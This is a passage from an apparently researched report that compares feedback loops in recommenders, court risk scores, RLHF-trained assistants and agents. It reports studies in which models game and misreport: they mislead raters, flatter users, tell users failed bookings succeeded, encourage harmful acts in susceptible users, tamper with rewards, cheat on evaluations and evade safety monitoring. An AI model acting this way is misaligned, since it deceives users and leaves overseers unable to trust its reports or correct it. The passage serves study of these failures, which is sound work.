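Together, the alternatives lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the thermometer gap by about 1.5 degrees. The effect is small, though the gap in the United States has grown by an average of only 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. The second and last alternatives also had statistically significant effects on their own.

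For the five alternatives combined, Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Their active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X.

The finding on polarization needs some caution because it was one of ten preregistered outcomes, and far fewer people answered the last survey (3,739) than the first (16,823). The researchers found no sign that the people who dropped out were different. A platform that changed its own feed might have a larger effect, since the extension worked only in desktop browsers and participants still saw the usual ranking on their phones. The researchers also cite a study by Gauthier and colleagues that switched users between algorithmic and chronological feeds. It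 found mixed results on political opinions and no change in affective polarization.

On balance, a feed can change attitudes, but the measured changes are small and depend on which posts move in the ranking. The results from Piccardi and from Stray are reasonably consistent with each other, and the studies that found no effect changed the feed in other ways.

None of this shows that a recommender has changed its own future labels, which are clicks and viewing time. Hostile posts could create such a loop. In a field experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that toxic content increases engagement, so a recommender trained on engagement may learn to promote it. Piccardi's experiment suggests that promoting hostile posts makes people more hostile. The loop would also require this added hostility to make people click on more hostile posts later, which these experiments did not test.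 The extra time on X could mean that users' interests had changed, or that they preferred the posts in front of them. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same feed after the experiment and comparing their clicks.

### Which outcome should a risk score target?

*Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2018) disputes the assumption that a risk score should predict the outcome under release. The comparison so far has treated the risk score as the easy case because that assumption seemed settled. Barabas and colleagues argue that the main ethical question about risk assessment is what it is for, and that people debating bias and accuracy take the answer for granted. If courts only predict crime, they learn nothing about how to prevent it, and they overlook the crime that the justice system causes.

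Part of their case is historical. In the 1970s, developers began building scores by regression, mainly from fixed facts such as age and criminal record. These facts predict rearrest fairly well, but no court can change them. A high score can therefore give a judge a reason not to release Dana, but it doesn't show what would help her stay out of trouble if she were released.

Later tools added factors that a programme might change, such as employment or drug use, but their developers still chose and weighted these factors by regression. Barabas and colleagues use an example from Prins and Reich to show the danger of this. Suppose heavy policing in a neighbourhood leads to more rearrests and also makes residents resent the police. Resentment will then predict rearrest, and a court might send people to therapy for it. The therapy won't reduce rearrests, because the policing caused both the rearrests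 and the resentment.

They propose that researchers use machine learning to find possible causes of crime and then test interventions, in randomised trials if possible. A Philadelphia trial they cite found that light community supervision of low-risk offenders reduced new crime more than intensive supervision did. But only 16 percent of evaluations of criminal justice interventions in the United States used random assignment, according to a survey they cite. Judges also have to decide about release every day and can't wait for a trial of each possible condition.

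Raji and colleagues accept that a forecast is sometimes enough, and they borrow the example of an umbrella to show when. We know that umbrellas keep people dry, so we need to predict only whether it will rain. We know detention's effect this well only while it lasts. The studies in Section 2 had to measure its effect on later arrests, because no forecast of risk could have supplied that.

When the effect of a decision is uncertain, an organisation can choose people by their baseline risk or by how much the decision would help. For detention and arrests, with t as a cutoff, the two rules are:

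detain if E[Y(0) | x] > t (baseline risk)

detain if E[Y(0) − Y(1) | x] > t (benefit)

Suppose 50 percent of group A would be arrested again whether judges released or detained them. In group B, 30 percent would be arrested again after release and 20 percent after detention. A court that can detain only one group would choose A if it went by baseline risk, and would prevent no arrests. If it went by benefit, it would choose B and prevent ten arrests per hundred people, but many people would find it unjust to jail the lower-risk group because detention reduces its rearrests.

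The moral objection is different when the decision offers help. Many American cities rank homeless people for housing with a questionnaire called the VI-SPDAT, which assesses how likely someone is to become homeless again within two years without extra support. Raji and colleagues see protecting the people who are worst off as a good reason to use this baseline risk, which is also easier to estimate than benefit. But if flats are scarce, giving them to the people who would benefit most does more good on average. Raji and colleagues write that organisations should argue openly about this choice instead of making it by accident when they adopt an existing tool. They add that an organisation may do more good by expanding or improving the help it offers than by ranking people better.

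Risk scores, then, also have a contested target, which makes them more like recommenders, but a difference remains. People in a court who argue about baseline risk and benefit are choosing between quantities built from Y(0) and Y(1), and both sides mean the same thing by an arrest. In Bob's case, the recommender's choice also changes the standard he uses to judge the result.

### Measuring influence without agreeing on the target

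People who disagree about what a system should aim for can still agree on how much it has changed its users. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* itself offers a definition that doesn't depend on the right objective. A system influences a person if the likely course of the person's cognitive states is different from what it would have been had the system done nothing:

P(c₀, c₁, c₂, … | system) ≠ P(c₀, c₁, c₂, … | inaction)

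Bob before his conversion and Bob after it would disagree about whether the recommender should have shown him conspiracy content, but they would agree that it changed him. This definition also covers accidental changes, unlike the control incentives in Section 4, which exist only if the change would improve the system's score.

The weak point is the definition of "inaction", because something has to appear at the top of a feed. In the clickbait example, the paper treats showing ordinary news as inaction, and calls this choice somewhat arbitrary. Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing two specified systems. Stray and colleagues measured a 1.5-degree difference in warmth toward the other party between the platforms' ranking and the alternatives they tested, without having to decide how warmly Americans ought to feel or which feed was neutral. Courts need to be just as specific, since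 a judge can release someone with cash bail, with supervision or with no conditions, and each may lead to a different arrest rate.

Developers can use this kind of measurement to detect that their labels have moved and to see which of two recommenders moves them more. They need more than that to correct the labels. If a court learns that detention adds 10 percentage points to a group's arrest rate, it can subtract them to recover the rate under release. If the video service learns that its feed tripled Maya's clicks on chess, it can work out how often she would have clicked with a different feed. But to train on that figure, it would have to decide to serve the preferences Maya would have had if she had never taken up chess, instead of the ones she has now.

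## Do assistants in training sway the people who rate them?

A recommender's users supply its labels in passing, by watching and clicking. An assistant's raters supply them deliberately, by choosing between its answers.

The views in Section 1 lead us to expect different things about assistants and their raters. If all four cases are one statistical problem, an assistant disturbs its ratings much as a risk score disturbs arrest records, and we mainly need to know how strongly the ratings respond. If it matters most whether training rewards influence, the disturbance should grow during training, because an answer that sways raters gets a high rating whether or not it deserves one.

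An assistant's answers can distort its ratings in at least three ways. A flaw can appear alongside good qualities, so raters who reward those qualities also reward the flaw. Answers can become more convincing without becoming more correct. And a model can learn to treat easily pleased raters differently. Researchers have produced all three effects in experiments, but under conditions quite unlike those in which companies train commercial assistants.

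### A flaw that travels with good answers

A comparison between two answers records which one the rater preferred, but not why. The answers also usually come from the model in training, so the model affects what raters choose between. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model to show what can go wrong as a result.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, was trained on two kinds of answer. One kind was helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", whatever the subject. The other never used the word and told people to do harmful things without any warning. After this training, the model mentioned AI in 42.4 percent of its answers to requests containing the phrase "can you", and in 11.8 percent of its answers to other requests.

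Then they put the model through ordinary RLHF. It wrote four answers to each of 5,120 requests, and GPT-4.1, a larger model standing in for human raters, ranked them. The best and worst answers to each request formed a pair. In 41.21 percent of the pairs, only the best answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12 percent only the worst did. Training on these pairs raised the share of answers that mentioned AI from 19.4 percent to 100 percent. The result was the same with reinforcement learning and with a method that learns from the pairs without a separate reward model.

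When the researchers gave GPT-4.1 pairs of otherwise similar answers, it chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4 percent of the time. To check that people would choose as GPT-4.1 had, they asked 20 workers on the website Prolific to pick the best and worst of four answers to 50 requests each. In 36.05 percent of cases, only the answer picked as best mentioned AI, and in 1.31 percent, only the answer picked as worst did. The researchers didn't train a model on the workers' choices, so this check covers only the labels.

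The reward model did come to favor the word "AI", giving the higher score to the version that contained it in 76.9 percent of otherwise similar pairs. An obvious remedy is to use a reward model that wasn't trained on these comparisons, so Hahm and colleagues tried four, all of which preferred answers without the word. But when each of these models picked the best of several answers, the share of picks that mentioned AI still rose as the number of answers grew, because the good answers mentioned AI. The researchers did not train the assistant against these four models.

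Picking among answers can by itself greatly increase how often the chosen answer mentions AI. In a version without the trigger phrase, 45.4 percent of single answers mentioned AI. If a reward model always picked such an answer when one was available, the share would be about 70 percent with two answers to choose from and 91 percent with four. With a reward model fitted to this version's own comparisons, the measured shares were 65.0 percent with two answers, 81.6 percent with four, and 97.2 percent with sixteen.

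Picking the best answer also amplified nine other traits the researchers built in, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla and statements in favour of the model's own survival. Even when answers that mentioned AI were only slightly better than the rest, their share rose from 11.0 percent with one answer to choose from to 33.2 percent with sixteen. Their share didn't rise when they were no better than the rest.

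The effect was smaller in models without the built-in link. The researchers fitted reward models to the original skewed pairs and used them to train two such models. Mentions of AI rose from 10.0 to 21.4 percent in one and from 11.0 to 15.0 percent in the other. A skewed set of comparisons can pass the flaw to a different model, but the smaller increases suggest that most of the original effect came from the link in the model's own answers.

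The researchers engineered that link and made it extreme, since the answers that didn't mention AI usually contained dangerous advice. A commercial assistant's weaker answers are rarely so bad, and its irrelevant habits probably appear in good and bad answers alike. Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether the problem arises in ordinary training. They cite work by Fulay and colleagues in which reward models trained to prefer true statements also showed a political leaning, so unwanted traits can accompany good ones without anyone intending it. But that work doesn't measure how often an assistant's own answers create such a link.

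The assistant doesn't sway the raters in this experiment. They judged quality and mostly got it right, and a gold label for quality would have favoured the same answers. Detention, by contrast, changes whether the arrest happens. A closer parallel is the example in Section 5 where resentment of the police predicts rearrest because heavy policing causes both. The reward model makes a similar mistake when it credits the word "AI" for the quality of the answers that contain it. A court that treated resentment as a cause of rearrest wouldn't make anyone more resentful, whereas an assistant trained on the reward model's mistake repeats the useless word in every answer.

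### Finding the flaw and removing it

Hahm and colleagues also tried to detect the problem. For each request, they sampled 512 answers and tested whether the model's internal representations of them fell into two groups, one with higher rewards than the other. The test flagged 50 of 200 requests for the engineered model and 2 of 200 for an ordinary one. The most common two-word phrase in the flagged requests was "can you", which was the trigger.

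The reported false positive rate is 56 percent. This seems to be the share of flags that were wrong, since only 44 percent of the flagged requests contained the trigger. That makes 28 wrong flags, or about 17 percent of the requests without the trigger. The test also missed 44 percent of the requests with it. The test is better for detecting that a model behaves oddly than for identifying which requests trigger the odd behavior. It was also used on two very distinct kinds of answer, and a subtler habit might not produce separate groups.

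Repairs that reduced the flaw also lost much of the improvement in quality. The researchers tested three kinds of reward model designed to ignore irrelevant features. WARM averages several reward models, InfoRM tries to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences, and RRM adds comparisons in which the rejected answer is a good answer to a different request. The table shows the results of reinforcement learning with each. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's, with ties counting as half a win.

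| Reward model | Highest share of answers that mentioned AI | Win rate reached |
|---|---|---|
| WARM | 1.00 | Above 0.9 |
| RRM | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| InfoRM | 0.59 | 0.64 |

Collecting new comparisons eventually helped. Over five rounds, the researchers added comparisons between the latest model's answers, refitted the reward model and trained again from the start. By the fifth round, nearly all the new answers mentioned AI, so the word no longer distinguished preferred answers from rejected ones. Both answers mentioned it in 64.52 percent of pairs, up from 3.12 percent in the first round. The word spread much more slowly in the fifth round, but the win rate also rose more slowly.

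The flaw became so common that the comparisons stopped rewarding it, but only after several rounds in which the model used the word constantly. In Section 2, by contrast, new data never revealed the mistake in the self-confirming score of 40, because judges released nobody in the group.

### More convincing but no more correct

Hahm's raters recognised the better answer. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training can make raters worse at this. The models are old and small by current standards, but the study used human judges and questions with gold labels, so it could measure the judges' approval separately from the answers' correctness.

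In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. Raters earned more for correct decisions, and they didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

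The key measure is the false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that raters accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it on questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | False approvals before | False approvals after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | +24.1 points |
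| Reading, reward model fitted to users' votes on Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | +23.5 points |
| Programming, two simple automated tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | +18.3 points |

Chatbot Arena is a public website where people compare answers from two models. Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, while overall approval rose by 6.0 to 14.3 points.

In the programming results, approval rose by 14.3 points and raters' mistakes rose by 14.4. If the share of correct programs had stayed the same, almost all the extra approval would have gone to programs that didn't work. A developer who looked only at approval would have thought the model was improving.

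After training, the reading model invented statistics that raters found persuasive and stopped contradicting itself when it argued for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the few tests raters thought to run. In one example, its program passed all the rater's tests but only 26.8 percent of the full set. The earlier version's program passed 58.3 percent, but raters could usually expose that version's incorrect programs with their first test.

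Several explanations other than persuasion fit the evidence poorly. Between 71 and 90 percent of raters, depending on the case, made more mistakes after the model's training, so a few gullible people don't account for the rise. Raters didn't try less hard either. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the later model's outputs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained with gold labels instead, correctness improved and the model misled raters far less when it was wrong. The problem therefore came from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

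But the experiment covers only one pass through the feedback loop. The misled raters did not supply labels for another reward model, so we don't know whether false approvals would have kept rising. The programming reward also came from automated tests that imitated how raters check code, not from raters. The experiment didn't vary the time limit either, and some of the effect might disappear if raters had an hour instead of three minutes.

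Researchers can measure a misled rater's mistake more easily than the effect of detaining a defendant. A court can't observe both Y(0) and Y(1) for Dana, but a broken program stays broken after a rater approves it. Someone else can test the same program with more time, and the gap between the two verdicts directly measures the rater's mistake.

But the assistant's incentives are much worse than a risk score's, because some of the persuasive habits that raised the reward model's predictions of approval in training also swayed people.

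### Agreement, and the conditions raters work in

An assistant can also please a rater by agreeing with a mistake. Researchers call this sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training will increase it. Suppose a share p of a model's answers to some request agree with the user's mistake. In an idealised version of RLHF, the share after training is

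new share = p · m₁ / (p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the answers that agree with the user's mistake, and m₀ is the same average over the answers that correct it, where r is the reward and β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards. If m₁ is three times m₀, agreement rises from 50 to 75 percent, or from 2 to about 6 percent. If the model never agrees with the mistake before training, this idealised training can't make it start.

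The formula holds for any trait, including needless mentions of AI. It depends on how much reward answers with the trait receive, not on why they receive it. So if a habit becomes more common during training, we can't tell from that alone whether it sways raters or just accompanies good answers.

The majority preference among raters also doesn't determine whether training increases or reduces sycophancy. For example, a sycophantic answer might beat nine out of ten corrections 60 percent of the time and lose to the tenth 99 percent of the time. It would win 54 percent of comparisons overall. But a standard reward model works in log-odds, where the one heavy defeat outweighs the nine narrow wins, so the sycophantic answer would get a slightly lower reward than the average correction. Training that changes the model only slightly would then reduce sycophancy.

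Shapira and colleagues took questions with known answers and added a user's mistaken belief to each. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The answers that agreed got the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

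These reward models favoured the truth in most cases, which counts against the claim that human feedback always teaches flattery. But a model that training led to support a third of its users' mistakes more strongly would still be a poor adviser. The researchers had to instruct a model to write both kinds of answer, so the 30 to 40 percent may not apply to what an assistant writes unprompted.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias is stronger when the person who wrote the request also rates the answers, since that person certainly holds the belief. They haven't tested this. If they are right, training on thumbs-up ratings from ordinary users will produce more sycophancy than training on comparisons by paid raters who judge other people's conversations.

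Working conditions might shift ratings too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stress may gradually change what raters reward, for instance if the same workers move between labelling disturbing material and comparing answers. Averaging would not remove a shift that many raters share. If calm raters are evenly split between a soothing answer and a blunt one, and strained raters choose the soothing one 60 percent of the time, a dataset with equal numbers of both groups will show a 55 percent preference for the soothing answer, however large the dataset is. This is still a hypothesis, and the paper gives a plan for testing it but no results. Unless the assistant's own answers caused the strain, the shift would also be more a measurement problem than a case of influence, similar to arrest records that depend on how closely the police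 watch a neighbourhood.

### User ratings and the GPT-4o update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday and began to reverse it the following Monday.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks user ratings probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. It adds that saved memories of past conversations may have made sycophancy worse in some cases.

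OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the sycophantic model. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the model to a small group of users, compared their ratings and usage with those of other users, and found that they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

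That user trial was a weak test because it relied on the same kind of judgement that had helped to train the model. If users give flattering answers a thumbs-up, users in the trial will favour them too. The hospital in Section 3 had a similar problem, because its survival model looked more accurate on records that the model's use had changed. In both cases an independent check would have been more informative than more data of the same kind.

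This is the best evidence that ratings can distort a real assistant, but it isn't a controlled experiment. The company calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report training a version with every change except the new reward, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

We also can't tell from thumbs-up data whether the model swayed anyone's judgement. A person who gives a thumbs-up to flattery may simply have enjoyed it. The rating then records that enjoyment accurately, and the company's mistake would be to treat enjoyment as a measure of help. But if the flattery persuaded people that a bad plan was good, it changed the judgement that the rating recorded.

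In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with answers that people later regret. But a longer horizon can also reward a system for making users easier to satisfy, as the example of Bob in Section 5 showed.

### Treating susceptible users differently

A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. By contrast, a user who presses thumbs-up has often just described their life at length. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would make a model exploit such information.

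The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an assistant already trained to avoid harm, and used other language models to play its users. In each of several rounds, the assistant talked to these users, and the researchers trained it on the conversations the users rated highest and lowest. When every user's ratings rewarded bad behaviour, the assistant learned it within a few rounds. In one setting, the assistant tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it for themselves, so the trained assistant often told them the booking had gone through.

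The researchers then made only some users susceptible, in a setting where people talk to the assistant as they might to a therapist. These users liked it when the assistant encouraged a harmful desire, such as taking drugs, and other users did not. Even when only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage the harmful desire with them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

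A small group of susceptible users can affect what an assistant learns if cues in the conversation help distinguish them from other users. Suppose 2 percent of users are susceptible, and encouragement gains one point of reward from each of them but loses one from anybody else. Encouraging everyone would greatly reduce the assistant's total reward. But if a cue appears for half of the susceptible users and only 1 percent of the others, about half of the people who show it are susceptible, so encouraging them roughly breaks even. With any better cue, encouraging them increases the total reward. In the simulation, the background descriptions of susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the researchers removed that hint.

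Ordinary tests are likely to miss this behaviour. If harmful advice rises by 30 percentage points for 2 percent of users, it rises by only 0.6 points overall. On standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained on users of whom 2 percent were susceptible scored the same as the original.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding standard safety examples to the training data had little effect on it, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data, though they improved the model's benchmark scores. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the ticket-booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by bringing up bad weather at the destination.

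This evidence shows what training can teach if some users reward harm, but not how many real users do. Williams and colleagues tested no real people, partly because it would be hard to do so ethically, and their simulated users followed instructions. They argue that a small minority of such users is enough to create the danger, which is plausible. But real cues may be much less reliable than those in a short description, and by the arithmetic above, a slightly less reliable cue would mean the behaviour no longer raised the model's expected reward.

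One of their settings is the closest parallel to detention in this section, because the assistant's advice changes what the user does, which then changes the rating. A user who is unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, asks for advice. If the user goes ahead, the simulation makes the experience pleasant, and the user rates the rest of the conversation more highly. The assistant learned in training to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.

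Williams and colleagues describe this setting as unrealistic. In most of the other examples, the assistant changes how the person rates its work but nothing else they do, and a better-informed rater can correct that rating. Once someone has started smoking and likes it, though, a careful second opinion can't correct their high rating, because the rating is then a true report.

### An experiment on a production assistant

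A company could settle much of this by training two copies of a commercial assistant from the same starting point, with the same requests and the same amount of training. One would learn from ordinary ratings, and the other from raters given plenty of time, fact-checking tools and, where one exists, the known solution. Both would go through several rounds, with new ratings of the latest answers each time, because experiments on human raters have so far covered only one round.

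After every round, new raters would judge wrong answers from both copies and the starting version, under ordinary conditions and without knowing which version wrote each answer. For a fair comparison, the company should use only questions that all three got wrong. If false approvals kept rising for the first copy but not the second, training on ordinary ratings would be making the assistant better at misleading people. Reliably detecting a rise in false approvals from 30 to 33 percent would take about 3,800 wrong answers from each version, a modest number for a large developer.

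The same answers could show whether a habit sways raters or just tends to appear in good answers. Editors would remove a habit that had become more common, such as a confident tone, from half of the answers without changing their content. If raters liked the edited versions just as much, the habit had probably spread because it came with good answers. If they liked them less, and the habit made no difference to correctness, they were responding to the habit itself.

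The company could test for special treatment, without showing bad advice to a real person, by sending the assistant identical requests with different users' saved memories attached. It would already know, from questions with gold labels, which users tended to approve of wrong answers. If the assistant gave worse advice when it had those users' memories, it would be doing what Williams and colleagues saw in simulation.

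In the last part, the company would randomly assign willing raters to use either the first copy or the starting version for a month, then ask all of them to judge the same set of old answers, which neither version had written. If the two groups judged those answers differently, the assistant would have changed the raters, and checking the assistant's answers more carefully wouldn't undo that change.

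## When agents can act on what measures their success

An assistant can affect its rating only through the text that a rater reads, while an agent can also edit files, run programs and send requests to other computers. Its developers want it to change things, so influence over the outcome isn't a fault in itself. For example, an agent that fixes a crashing program earns a higher reward by doing its job.

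The important thing is how the agent influenced the label. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair the checkout page of an online shop and rewards it for the share of automated tests that pass. The agent can raise the reward through the task, by repairing the page, or through the measurement, by editing the tests so they always pass. The repair might also have a side effect, such as slowing down the shop's stock database and making other tests fail next week.

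### The same three paths in detention

Detention works through the task when it prevents crime while a person is in jail, since that is one of its purposes. It has a side effect when someone like Dana loses her job because she was detained and becomes more likely to offend later. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found both patterns in arrest records from Philadelphia and Miami.

Detention might also change what the police record about the same behaviour. An officer who knows that Dana has been in jail may arrest her for something that would get a stranger only a warning. Conversely, a fight that would lead to an arrest in the street may lead only to a disciplinary hearing in jail.

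In the invented group from Section 2, 30 percent are arrested after release and 40 percent after detention. Detention may cause more crime. Alternatively, 60 percent of the group may offend whatever the judge decides, with police arresting half of these offenders after release and two-thirds after detention. Both explanations fit the same arrest rates, so the judge-leniency design, which compares arrests, can't separate them. A court would want to know which is right, because more crime after detention is a reason to detain fewer people, while more arrests for the same amount of crime are a reason to distrust the label.

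### Earning the same reward in different ways

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish the reward an agent receives from the reward its designers intended:

recorded reward = R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

intended reward = R(Sₜ; Θ*)

Here Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, Θ* is the scoring rule the designers had in mind, and Θₜ is the rule in force, such as the current code of the tests. The agent's actions can change both Sₜ and Θₜ. The designers assume that certain conditions hold, such as the agent leaving the test code alone, and that Θₜ will then match Θ*, at least eventually. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences Θₜ by breaking one of these conditions. It can also leave the rule intact and tamper with the function's input by falsifying the information the rule uses.

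Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid on which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. In a version adapted here, there are two of each, and the reward at every step is

a × (diamonds in the goal) + b × (rocks in the goal)

The designers want diamonds and no rocks, so they set a to 1 and b to −1. But one square of the grid switches b to 1 when the agent steps on it, and another adds a false diamond to the camera picture the program uses to calculate the reward.

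| What the agent does | What is really in the goal | Recorded reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes in both diamonds | 2 diamonds | 2 | 2 |
| Switches b to 1 and pushes in both rocks | 2 rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Adds two false diamonds to the picture | Nothing | 2 | 0 |
| Switches b to 1 and pushes in everything | 2 diamonds, 2 rocks | 4 | 0 |

Someone who saw only a recorded reward of 2 couldn't tell whether the agent had done its task. Training can't distinguish the two cases either, and it would even reinforce the behavior in the last row more strongly, given enough steps for the extra work to yield more reward.

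An agent can also earn unintended reward without tampering. If the designers forgot to require whole diamonds, an agent could break one into ten pieces and score ten. It would be exploiting a badly written rule without changing the rule or the camera. Researchers use the broader term reward hacking for getting unintended reward in any of these ways.

Whether an action counts as tampering depends on what the designers meant to keep fixed, so you can't tell from a log of actions alone. For example, an agent that edits a faulty test isn't tampering if a developer asked it to correct that test. Similarly, an officer's quicker arrest of Dana distorts a label meant to measure crime, but it is a genuine outcome if the label is meant to measure arrests.

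### Reward hacking in real training

The grid shows that tampering can benefit an agent, but not that trained models do it. Some evidence comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which described its own problems with reward hacking in August 2026. According to Xataka's *Anthropic detuvo el entrenamiento de su nueva IA por una sencilla razón* (2026), a model called Mythos Preview had learned that adding many caveats raised its score on a reward for honesty. It also wrote comments to a supposed reviewer in tasks that weren't meant to have one. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from three days earlier and changed the training environment.

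The extra caveats raised the rewards the model was learning from, so they affected its training labels. As far as the report shows, though, the model exploited a poor measure of honesty without changing the measure.

In April, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month to check them, and found faults in more than 10 percent. Human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about real faults as false alarms. We can't conclude that 10 percent of the rewards were wrong, because a model may never exploit a fault, and some of the faults were broken tasks or incorrect settings.

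Anthropic then deliberately trained a model on 80 of its environments that it knew were open to reward hacking. *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, a 2026 study by Qi and colleagues, reports that in simulated tests the resulting model, "Hacker-Opus", tampered with its reward, carried out unauthorised cyberattacks and tried to evade safety monitoring. According to ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), the model had not behaved as dangerously before this training, so the training is the likely cause. Because Anthropic chose the environments for their faults, the experiment shows what heavy exposure to reward hacking can do but does not establish what ordinary training usually does.

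The bad behaviour also had limits. Qi and colleagues found no sign that the model sought reward beyond the current task or tried to preserve itself. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026) points out that it was no worse than an ordinary Claude model on ethical tests unrelated to hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do such things by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader easy to see.

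An earlier Anthropic study (MacDiarmid and colleagues, November 2025) also found that the effects of reward hacking spread. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites it as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models behave worse on prompts unlike those in training. The paper suggests that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from the task.

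More training on the same reward is unlikely to help. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small test worlds that includes a version of the rocks and diamonds. It found that reinforcement learning didn't correct the failures, as we would expect when the training maximises the reward that caused them.

### Doing the task or pleasing the grader

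An agent that repairs the checkout page may do so because the user wants a working page or because the grader rewards one. It will behave the same way in either case as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to distinguish these motives by changing what a model believes about its grader.

The researchers generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, about the preferences of the grader and of users. In one set, the grader prefers one harmless style of code and users prefer another. The other set reverses these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, then compared how often the two copies used a given style. If each copy uses the style described as the grader's preference in its training documents, the model is following the grader's preferences rather than the users'.

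The documents have to describe two parties whose preferences conflict. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. With conflicting preferences, the method correctly identified whom a model was trying to please when researchers had trained it to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership.

They then applied the method to versions of o3, an OpenAI model, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

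| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 24% | 40% |
| Late in training | 9% | 87% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Later versions also tended to side more with the grader on 14 coding tests. The results changed little across versions when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, which suggests that later versions don't just respond more strongly to any document.

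These numbers don't describe the o3 that the public used, because that model had safety training. The early version broke its promise less often after reading either set of documents than before, so the documents may also have made honesty more prominent in general. A model that follows its grader's preferences has not tampered with anything, but unlike a model that wants to help the user, it has a reason to tamper if it finds a way.

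We can't rely on a model's written reasoning to reveal this motive. In other tests designed to bring it out, the o3 versions reasoned openly about the grader in 30 to 32 percent of attempts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent. So in at least 7 percent of attempts, they took actions aimed at the grader without mentioning it.

### One model with three time horizons

Researchers who detect cheating still have to decide how to count it. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR considered the model to be cheating when it exploited bugs in the test environment or used a strategy that the task prohibited. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public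 model METR had tested with the same software.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

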